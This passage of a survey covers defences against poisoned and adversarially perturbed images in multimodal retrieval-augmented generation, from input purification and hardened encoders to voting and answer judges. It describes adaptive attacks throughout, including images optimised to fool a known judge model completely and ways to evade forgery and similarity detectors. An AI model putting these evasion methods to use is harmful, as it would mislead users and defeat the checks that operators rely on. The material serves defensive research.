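Bit-depth reduction erases some of an attacker's pixel changes but enlarges others. With 16 levels, the permitted values are 17 apart. If the attacker lowers a value from 120 to 112, both values round to 119 and the change disappears. If the attacker lowers a value from 115 to 107, however, the original rounds to 119 and the altered value to 102, so the change grows from 8 levels to 17. A shift of 8 crosses a rounding boundary for about 8 of every 17 starting values, so the average shift stays the same. Pure white areas are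 an exception, because 255 lowered by 8 always rounds back to 255. The method might therefore work better on digitally produced pages than on grey X-rays, but this is untested.

DiffPure has to balance removing the perturbation against preserving the picture. Its first step is

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\;n,$$

where $n$ is random noise and $a$ sets how much of the picture remains. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1. With $a=0.9$, the noise has a typical size of 0.32, about five times what remains of an 8/255 perturbation. The diffusion model then restores what it considers a plausible picture. With more noise, less of the perturbation survives, but the model also has to guess more of the detail, which is a serious problem if the detail is a digit in a table or a faint shadow on a lung.

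### Attacks that take the transformation into account

An adaptive attacker minimises the average loss over the transformations $T$ that the operator might apply:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(T(x+\delta)\big)\big].$$

Randomness therefore doesn't fully protect against attacks, because the attacker can average over many random draws. Rounding, as in JPEG, blocks the gradient, but the attacker can ignore the rounding step during the backward pass. Han and colleagues used this approximation for the models' own image processing in their watermark attack on document pages.

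Their watermark designed for several page sizes at once is an adaptive attack on resizing. On InternVL2.5, with pages limited to 1,280 pixels, it succeeded 63.9% of the time, recovering about two thirds of the success rate that the ordinary attack lost to resizing. At the original size, its success rate was less than three percentage points below the ordinary attack's. On Qwen2.5-VL, it recovered only a fifth of the loss, and its success rate varied irregularly with the size limit, from 32.9% at 1,280 pixels to 22.8% at 1,600 and 40.9% at 1,920. Resizing therefore protected Qwen2.5-VL fairly well against this attack but hardly protected InternVL2.5.

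Han and colleagues attacked models that read a page directly. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shang and colleagues recomputed their images to account for the transformations. Shereen and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on visual document RAG, but against defences at later stages, such as an answer judge, not JPEG compression.

### Detecting manipulated images

Image forensics looks for traces of editing. TruFor, a forgery detector from 2023, looks for regions that don't match the rest of the image. It uses both the visible picture and its noise pattern, which depends on the camera and later processing. Liang and colleagues ran TruFor on 180 of their Vis-Poison images, and it blocked seven (3.89%). The mean score was 0.11, far below the default threshold of 0.5.

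One likely reason is how the attacker edits the pictures. Pasting an object into a photograph leaves a region with noise that differs from the rest. But a modern editing model can regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged, so there may be no mismatched region to find.

A lower threshold would catch more of the images, but Liang and colleagues don't report scores for genuine images, so the number of false alarms is unknown. False alarms matter because poisoned entries are rare. In a collection of 30,000 images, 30 of them poisoned, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine images would raise about 300 false alarms. At TruFor's measured detection rate, it would find about one of the 30 poisoned images.

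Liang and colleagues didn't optimise the pictures against TruFor, so the attack was not adaptive. An attacker could run the detector before publishing and discard the few pictures it flags.

Zhao and colleagues tried a different kind of detector, which embeds each figure in a paper and searches a database of known attack images for the most similar one. It found 90.3% of the manipulated figures, with an overall accuracy of 93.5%. The method depends on new attacks resembling known ones. Zhao and colleagues tested it on attack templates missing from the database, but not on figures recomputed to evade it. An attacker with access to the embedding model could add a loss term that moves the figure away from the known attacks, just as a retrieval loss moves an image towards a question.

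### Training the encoder on adversarial images

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness itself. During training, an attack alters each image to make the model's loss as large as possible, and the model then learns from the altered image. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

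The inner maximum is the attacker's best perturbation $\delta$ for an image $x$ with label $y$, and the outer minimum adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Training usually approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD, so each update takes several times as much compute as usual.

TeCoA, a 2022 method, applied adversarial training to CLIP. It trains the image encoder to move an altered image's embedding closer to the text embedding of the correct class name. This requires labelled images, and the encoder can lose some of its general ability as it adapts to those classes.

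*Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced an unsupervised alternative, FARE, which needs neither labels nor the text encoder. It compares the new encoder $\phi$ with a frozen copy of the original, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Suppose the original encoder maps a clean picture to (3, 4). The new encoder maps the clean picture to (3.1, 3.9) and the worst altered version to (3.5, 3.2). Their squared distances from (3, 4) are 0.02 and 0.89, and the loss is the larger of these, 0.89. The clean picture is itself one of the permitted versions ($\delta=0$), so its distance can never exceed the loss. Lowering the loss therefore limits the effect of alterations and also keeps clean embeddings close to their original values, which lets a vision-language model use the new encoder without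 retraining.

*Robust CLIP* also proves that an encoder whose embeddings stay close to the original ones preserves their cosine similarities with texts. A simple bound of this kind, for any text embedding $u$, is

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),u)-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),u)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert}.$$

If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.2, its similarity to any other embedding changes by at most 0.04. If every altered version of an image within the perturbation budget stayed this close to the original embedding, an attacker could raise an irrelevant page's score by at most 0.04, far too little to outrank a good match. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it lowers the average loss on the training images, and PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

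Researchers judge hardened encoders by *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, and *robust accuracy*, the share still classified correctly under attack. The usual test is adaptive because it computes the perturbations on the hardened encoder itself. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget used in the test. The encoders released with *Robust CLIP* were trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while many attacks on multimodal RAG use 8/255 or more.

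*LORE* (2025) limits the loss of clean accuracy by adding a constraint to training. In simplified form, training brings the embeddings of altered pictures as close as possible to the original encoder's clean embeddings, provided that the new clean embeddings stay within a set distance of them. A multiplier raises the penalty whenever the encoder breaks this constraint. The paper reports much better robustness than CLIP on image classification, with little loss of clean accuracy.

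A small loss in classification doesn't guarantee a small loss in retrieval. In the example above, each score can move by 0.04, so two pages are guaranteed to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than 0.08. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels that often differ clearly, whereas a search may compare thousands of pages that cover the same subject and have nearly equal scores.

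The closest test of retrieval is in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which hardened both of CLIP's encoders and used captions to search for MS COCO photographs. Changing one or two characters in a caption made ordinary CLIP retrieve unrelated photographs, while the hardened model usually still ranked the right one first. Hardening slightly worsened results on unaltered captions. The test shows that a hardened model can still search well, but it doesn't show that the model resists poisoned images, because it altered only the captions.

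In text-only RAG, *RAGuard* (2026) fine-tuned a retriever on triples of a question, a genuine document and a poisoned one, training it to rank the genuine document higher by a fixed margin. The paper warns that the retriever may have partly memorised the right documents for its training questions, and it makes no claim about other kinds of data. The corresponding experiment for images would use a hardened encoder as the retriever in a RAG system and recompute the poisoned images against it. No such experiment seems to have been published yet.

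### The cost of changing the encoder

Similarity scores are meaningful only if the question's embedding and the stored embeddings belong to the same space, so an operator who switches to an unrelated encoder must embed the whole knowledge base again. ColPali's vectors for a single page take up about 262 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Storing the vectors for 1.2 million pages takes about 315 gigabytes, and twice that while the old and new versions run side by side. One graphics processor embedding ten pages per second would take about 33 hours to process them all.

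FARE seems to avoid this problem because its embeddings of clean images stay close to the old ones and the text encoder doesn't change. The operator could keep the stored embeddings and use the new encoder only for new images. But a poisoned image already in the collection would keep the embedding that the vulnerable encoder gave it, so earlier attacks would remain in place.

The change takes much less work if only the user's question contains an image. In the system that Medusa attacks, the stored entries are written reports. With FARE, their embeddings stay valid, and the operator only has to replace the encoder that processes incoming X-rays.

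In either case, the operator has to measure retrieval quality again. A retriever fine-tuned for the task may need to be fine-tuned again, which could undo some of the robustness unless the training data also includes adversarial images. The generator usually has its own image encoder, so hardening the retriever doesn't protect the generator from perturbed images that still reach it.

### When the visible content is false

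Compression, resizing and purification are meant to preserve what a picture shows. If an attacker edits a photograph to make a pub's red downspouts black, the downspouts will still be black after JPEG compression. A transformation strong enough to hide the false colour would also hide the true colour in genuine photographs.

A hardened encoder has the same limitation, because its training keeps the embedding of $x+\delta$ close to that of $x$ on the assumption that $x$ is trustworthy. In Vis-Poison, $x$ is the false picture, and there is no hidden $\delta$ to resist. If adversarial training makes an encoder rely more on visible features, the encoder may even represent the false detail more faithfully.

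Forensics could in principle detect that such a picture was edited, but that wouldn't establish whether it is false. News photographs and product pictures often have corrected colours, and an unedited photograph of the wrong bird can still support a false answer. Liang and colleagues conclude that defences have to check whether visual evidence is consistent and factually correct, which requires information from outside the picture.

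## Defending retrieval, context and answer

After an image has passed any checks on its pixels, the system stores it, retrieves it, puts it in the generator's context and returns an answer. An operator can add a defence at each of these steps. These defences only have to keep the poisoned entry out of the context or limit its influence there, even if the perturbation remains. Some of them could therefore also work against pictures with false content.

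### Controlling sources and filtering entries

The operator's earliest decision is whose entries to accept. Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, a method for text that includes the authority of a source in the retrieval score. A simple version of the idea is a weighted sum of similarity $s$ and authority $a$:

$$\text{score}=(1-\beta)\,s+\beta\,a.$$

Suppose a poisoned page from an unknown website has a similarity of 0.70 and an authority of 0.10, while the best genuine page has 0.62 and 0.80. With $\beta=0.2$, the poisoned page scores 0.58 and the genuine one 0.656, so the genuine page ranks first.

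Source control helps less against an employee who uploads to a trusted document store, or someone who edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, because the malicious entry comes from a source the operator trusts. An operator could hold back new versions for a few days so that editors have time to revert bad changes, but answers would be less current. Records of who added each entry also help after an attack. Tran and colleagues list methods such as RAGForensics that trace a bad answer to the documents responsible, which the operator can then delete.

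Filters examine the entry itself, and most work on text. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) present FilterRAG in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It checks for a property that distinguishes PoisonedRAG's malicious texts from clean ones, and they report performance close to that of the original system. However, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers 13 attacks and 7 defences and concludes that current defences don't protect RAG robustly.

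Liang and colleagues ran a text filter on 180 of their Vis-Poison pictures. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each picture, a detector from OpenAI's Guardrails library searched the caption for attempts to manipulate the model, and Qwen3.6-Plus checked the caption's claims on the web. Together, these checks blocked 41 of the 180 captions (22.78%).

The same checks worked much better against attacks that put their message in text. They blocked every PoisonedEye entry in the sample because these entries contain instructions to the generator. They also often blocked entries from PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG, which state the false claim in words. The filter checks the malicious text itself in these attacks, but for Vis-Poison it checks a caption that may omit the altered detail.

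An operator could instead run the check when a question arrives. A model would answer the question from the picture, putting a detail such as a rooster's extra toe into text, and a fact checker would look up that answer. But this adds a web search to every question, and if the web reliably has the answer, the system may not need the picture at all.

None of these text checks would catch the pixel attack on document pages, because the perturbation adds no words and the page's visible text is ordinary.

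Another filter for image-text entries compares each picture with its caption. Edemacu and Shokri found that false and genuine captions had nearly the same similarity to their pictures with all four retrievers. This was effectively an adaptive test, since their attack discards any caption that falls below a similarity threshold. They suggest matching regions of the picture with parts of the caption, which would make it harder for a false claim about a visible detail to pass.

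### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing each question before the search did little to stop the attacks in a preprint by Shereen and colleagues, even though targeted attacks are often computed for one exact wording. When Llama-3.1-8B paraphrased the questions, their universal image still ranked first and produced the exact refusal for 95% of them. In the targeted attack, retrieval and similarity to the attacker's answer both stayed at 1.00.

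The universal result is unsurprising because that image already had to work on questions the attacker hadn't seen. The targeted result is more informative but covers only one question. Both results are consistent with a good retriever giving similar embeddings to questions with the same meaning.

Edemacu and Shokri's test covers far more questions. Paraphrasing barely changed how often the retriever found the false captions, and it lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points across 16 combinations of question set, retriever and generator. On MultimodalQA, success fell by about 1.9 points, but so did the share of correct answers. The paraphrases probably made some questions harder to answer, which would explain both drops even if paraphrasing gave no protection. Ha and colleagues also report that their two attacks on image-text entries bypass existing defences,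 including paraphrasing.

### Changing the retriever or adding a second one

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, add a small trained component to the retriever. They keep the weights of a CLIP-style model fixed and insert a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, beside the ordinary tokens in every layer of its image and text encoders. Layer $\ell$ of $L$ gets

$$m_\ell=r^{\lceil 3\ell/L\rceil-1}$$

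vectors, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 12 layers and $r=4$, for example, the first four layers get one vector each, the next four get four, and the last four get 16, for a total of 84. Liu and colleagues put most of them in the late layers because these largely determine how well an image matches a text. The prompts add less than 1% to the model's parameters.

Training alternates between attack and defence. The attack step uses PGD to make poisoned image-text entries that the current retriever ranks high. The defence step then adjusts the prompts so that the genuine entry outscores them. An extra term keeps clean embeddings close to their original values, much as FARE does.

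The next table compares the system with and without DSPrompt. The last two columns show how closely retrieval and answers with DSPrompt matched those of a system not under attack.

| Attack and data | Poisoned entry in top three | Attack success | Retrieval preserved | Answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 88.05% → 6.96% | 81.15% → 6.66% | 98.84% | 93.18% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 88.84% → 5.40% | 62.67% → 4.40% | 99.23% | 95.40% |
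| MM-PoisonRAG (global), WebQA | 94.00% → 0.56% | 87.00% → 0.64% | 69.54% | 80.21% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, InfoSeek | 100.00% → 18.00% | 60.00% → 12.00% | 92.88% | 70.00% |

PoisonedEye is the type of attack used in training, while the other two are new. The defence clearly works beyond its training examples. However, the WebQA result contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that the loss of retrieval quality is nearly zero. Testing new types of attack also doesn't show how well the defence would resist an adaptive attacker, who would have the finished prompts and compute images to defeat them.

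DSPrompt relies on poisoned entries scoring high because of a perturbation rather than real relevance, so it should do little against Vis-Poison.

An operator could instead run two different retrievers and accept only the pages that both find. Edemacu and Shokri suggest filtering by disagreement among retrievers as future work. This should work against the pixel attack on document pages, because that attack didn't transfer between retrievers. In the preprint's tests, ColPali had a relevant page in its top five for 98% of questions and GME for 94%. If their misses are independent, both would find a relevant page for about 92% of questions.

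An attacker who knew of this defence would optimise the attack on both retrievers. The one-question image that Shereen and colleagues computed on all six models reached GME's top five in only 20% of attempts, so at most 20% would have passed both retrievers. An attack computed on just these two would probably succeed more often. The defence would do little against Vis-Poison or against Edemacu and Shokri's own false captions, since both attacks work across several retrievers.

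### Retrieving more entries

Raising $k$ gives the generator more genuine entries beside the poisoned one. Shereen and colleagues tested this in the preprint with CLIP and SmolVLM. The table shows how often the universal attack produced the exact refusal and how similar the answer was to the attacker's in the one-question attack:

| Image optimised for | Universal, $k=1$ | Universal, $k=5$ | One question, $k=1$ | One question, $k=5$ |
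|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page in context | 95% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| Five pages in context | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Retrieving five pages completely stopped the original attack, even though CLIP's top five contained a relevant page for only 44% of questions. The extra pages must therefore have disrupted the perturbation even when they didn't contain the right answer. The generator processes all the pages together, and the attacker had optimised the image to work on its own.

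The adaptive attack included four random pages in the optimisation and succeeded on all 20 or so test questions. The context almost certainly contained the correct page for some of these questions, but this didn't prevent the refusal. The image also worked at $k=1$, so an attacker who doesn't know $k$ loses nothing by preparing for five pages. But in the published version, such attacks worked well only with CLIP, so a larger context may still protect a system whose retriever usually finds the right page.

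Vis-Poison usually still works when the generator receives several pictures, unlike pixel patterns tuned to a particular context, which can fail entirely. Liang and colleagues took 180 cases in which the poisoned picture ranked first and gave the generators three retrieved pictures instead of one. Average generation success fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. The drop was 11.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 10.6 for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. A model can still read a false detail in one picture when others are present.

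The additional pictures were everyday scenes from COCO that rarely contradicted the false one, so the test can't show whether better evidence would help.

A larger $k$ also makes retrieval easier for the attacker. The retriever in this test, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, ranked the poisoned picture first for 84.05% of questions in the main experiment, which implies an end-to-end success rate of about 59% at $k=1$. With generation success at 63.1%, the attacker would match that rate if the picture reached the top three for 94% of questions. Operators should therefore measure the whole system before treating a larger context as a defence.

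### Answering from each entry separately

When five pictures share one context, a malicious picture can affect how the generator interprets the other four. Isolate-then-aggregate prevents this by asking the generator the same question five times, each time with only one picture, and then combining the answers. A malicious picture can still determine the answer generated from it, but it can't change the other four.

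Suppose a user asks for the colour of a pub's downspouts, which are really red, and each poisoned picture shows them as black:

| Pictures retrieved | Votes for red | Votes for black | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five genuine | 5 | 0 | Red |
| Four genuine, one poisoned | 4 | 1 | Red |
| Two genuine, three poisoned | 2 | 3 | Black |

The method can support a certificate, which is a guarantee that holds whatever the malicious entries contain. Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer without an attack, and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. If $m$ malicious entries replace genuine ones, the worst they can do is take $m$ votes from the leader and give them all to the runner-up. The leader still wins if

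$$n_1-m>n_2+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}.$$

A 5–0 vote can withstand two malicious entries, and a 4–1 vote can withstand one. The guarantee also covers adaptive attacks because it does not depend on how the attacker made the entries. It protects the leading answer even if that answer is wrong, so the system still needs good genuine evidence.

Three poisoned pictures don't always outvote the two genuine ones. If each poisoned picture independently produces the attacker's answer 70% of the time, all three work in 34% of cases. If only two work and the generator reads both genuine pictures correctly, the attacker gets a tie at best. Independence is doubtful, though, because an edit that works on one picture of a pub will probably work on another.

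Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG, introduced for text in 2024, applies this approach to longer answers, which rarely match word for word. As Shereen and colleagues describe it, the system either builds an answer from the most common keywords in the separate answers or averages the probabilities they give each next token. Suppose four genuine entries give "red" a probability of 0.6 and "black" 0.1, while a poisoned one gives "black" a probability of 1. The averages are 0.48 for "red" and 0.28 for "black", so "red" wins. With three poisoned entries and two genuine ones, "black" wins by 0.64 to 0.24. RobustRAG's certificate likewise depends on each malicious entry affecting only its own isolated output.

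Isolation reduces performance on clean questions. Shereen and colleagues note that the RobustRAG and TrustRAG papers both report significant drops on benign data. Such a drop is likely in visual document RAG because a question often has only one relevant page. If the system retrieves five pages for such a question, at most one can supply the answer, and the other four should produce "not stated". A rule that requires several matching answers would discard the correct one. A rule that ignores "not stated" would accept it, but one poisoned page would then force a 1–1 tie. The certificate for a 1–0 vote covers no malicious entries. Questions that combine facts from two pages are also a problem, because neither page is enough by itself.

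Isolation may work better against the universal attack. If the system treats a refusal as "not stated", the poisoned page is not counted and a single correct page can still determine the answer. This defense seems untested, and an attacker could respond by making the model produce a false statement instead of a refusal.

TrustRAG is designed for cases where an attacker controls many of the retrieved documents. It uses K-means clustering and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, to filter out suspicious documents, then combines the rest with the language model's own knowledge. A single poisoned picture forms no suspicious cluster, and word overlap doesn't apply to images without text. Clustering would have a better chance of catching five near-identical entries, as in one version of the global attack by Ha and colleagues.

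### Multimodal versions of isolation

IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, is designed for image-text entries. According to Liang and colleagues, it isolates the retrieved entries to reduce the influence of poisoned text. Liu and colleagues say it also checks whether each picture matches its text and compares several references to separate out harmful ones.

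They criticise IRAG for needing multiple redundant references for every question, a condition that also limits voting. An encyclopedia with several photographs of a famous building may meet this condition, but a company archive with one page on each contract won't. Checking that pictures match their text should also do little against Edemacu and Shokri's captions, which are chosen to match, or against Vis-Poison, where the attacker doesn't write the text.

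Eletter and colleagues separate kinds of evidence instead of individual entries. Their method, source-aware trust resolution, produces one answer from the model's own knowledge, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text and picture together, then chooses among them or falls back to a safer response. On 110 questions, each tested under 16 combinations of clean and polluted evidence, the best version had a balanced score of 0.816, compared with 0.699 for always using text and picture together. A simpler router, which also chooses between answers, scored 0.794, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the best version's selection rule. On questions that only a picture can answer, the method would have fewer useful answers to choose from.

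*VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a multimodal model to write an analysis of each retrieved sample before it answers. Parts of the output are scored separately during training, which helps the model learn to write long analyses. This training could teach a model to notice irrelevant or contradictory samples. However, the method is weaker than isolation if all the samples share one context, because a malicious picture could influence the analysis of the others.

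### Judging the answer

The last defence is a judge, a second call to a vision-language model that evaluates the answer before the user sees it. In the preprint, Shereen and colleagues had the judge give three scores from 0 to 1, for the retrieved image's relevance to the question, the answer's faithfulness to the image, and the answer's relevance to the question. The next table lists these scores in that order for images retrieved by CLIP. The adaptive attack adds a loss term to make a judge approve, as in the published test of page relevance.

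| Attack | Judge | No judge in the optimisation | Optimised on this judge | Optimised on the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | SmolVLM | 0.55, 0.30, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Universal | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Targeted | SmolVLM | 0.65, 0.75, 0.20 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.65, 0.00 |
| Targeted | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.00, 0.00 |

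Qwen2.5-VL detected both attacks until the attacker optimised against it, and then it approved everything. Images optimised on SmolVLM almost never fooled Qwen2.5-VL. When images optimised on Qwen2.5-VL were tested on SmolVLM, two of its three scores for the targeted attack stayed high, probably because SmolVLM scores leniently even without an adaptive attack, as in the published test. An operator who required all three scores to be high would still have rejected these answers, because the third score was zero.

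These results support keeping the judge secret, provided it is strict enough to catch the ordinary attack. The judge should also be a different model from the generator, since an attacker with white-box access to the generator would otherwise have the judge's weights too. Secrecy is only a partial defence, because there are few widely used open models and an attacker could optimise on several of them at once. An attacker who can submit questions could also learn about the judge by seeing which answers get through.

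If a system used several judges and rejected an answer when any of them flagged it, an attacker would have to fool them all with the same pixels. Each additional judge adds a loss to an optimisation that already has to work against the retriever and the generator. More judges also mean more computation and more false rejections. If three judges each reject 4% of good answers independently, together they reject about 11.5%.

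The adaptive result also suggests a simpler improvement, which is to show the relevance judge only the question and the answer, so that pixel changes can't directly affect its decision. The universal attack's refusal is irrelevant to any question, and both judges gave it 0.00 for answer relevance before the attacker optimised against them. The same refusal could score 1.00 only if the judge also received the altered image. A judge without the image would catch the refusal but still approve a plausible false answer.

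If a judge blocks the refusal, the user still has no useful answer, so the system also has to discard the suspicious page and try again with the remaining ones.

Judges of this kind will probably do little against Vis-Poison. The picture is relevant to the question, and the answer describes the picture faithfully and addresses what the user asked, so all three scores should be high even though the answer is false. Detecting the error requires independent evidence about the subject.

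### The defences compared

A dash means that none of the results above measure the item.

| Defence | Attack stopped | Adaptive test | Cost on clean questions | Evidence in multimodal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source authority | Entries from unknown sources, but not from trusted insiders | — | May exclude good new sources | None, methods for text |
| Text checks | All sampled PoisonedEye entries, 22.78% of Vis-Poison captions | — | — | 180 pictures (Liang and colleagues) |
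| Picture-caption similarity | None of note | False captions chosen to pass | — | Four retrievers (Edemacu and Shokri) |
| Paraphrasing | Almost none | Not needed by the attacker | Possibly about 2 points on MultimodalQA | Page images and image-text entries |
| DSPrompt | Success cut from 60–87% to 1–12% | Attacks recomputed in training, finished prompts — | 1–30% of retrieval quality | Three attack types, four datasets (Liu and colleagues) |
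| Larger $k$ | Original pixel attack fully, Vis-Poison by 7 points | Universal attack: 100% success with CLIP | More computation | Pages ($k=5$) and photographs ($k=3$) |
| Isolation and voting, RobustRAG | A minority of malicious entries, if enough genuine ones agree | Certificate covers any content | Significant drop, one generator call per entry | None, tested on text |
| TrustRAG | Many similar malicious documents | — | Significant drop | None, tested on text |
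| IRAG | Poisoned text in image-text entries | — | Needs redundant entries and extra computation | Designed for image-text entries |
| Source-aware trust resolution | Some polluted text and pictures | — | Up to three candidate answers per question | 110 questions (Eletter and colleagues) |
| Answer judge | Pixel attacks, if the judge is strict | Known judge fooled completely, strict unknown judge almost never | Extra model calls, false rejections — | Two judges with CLIP (Shereen and colleagues) |
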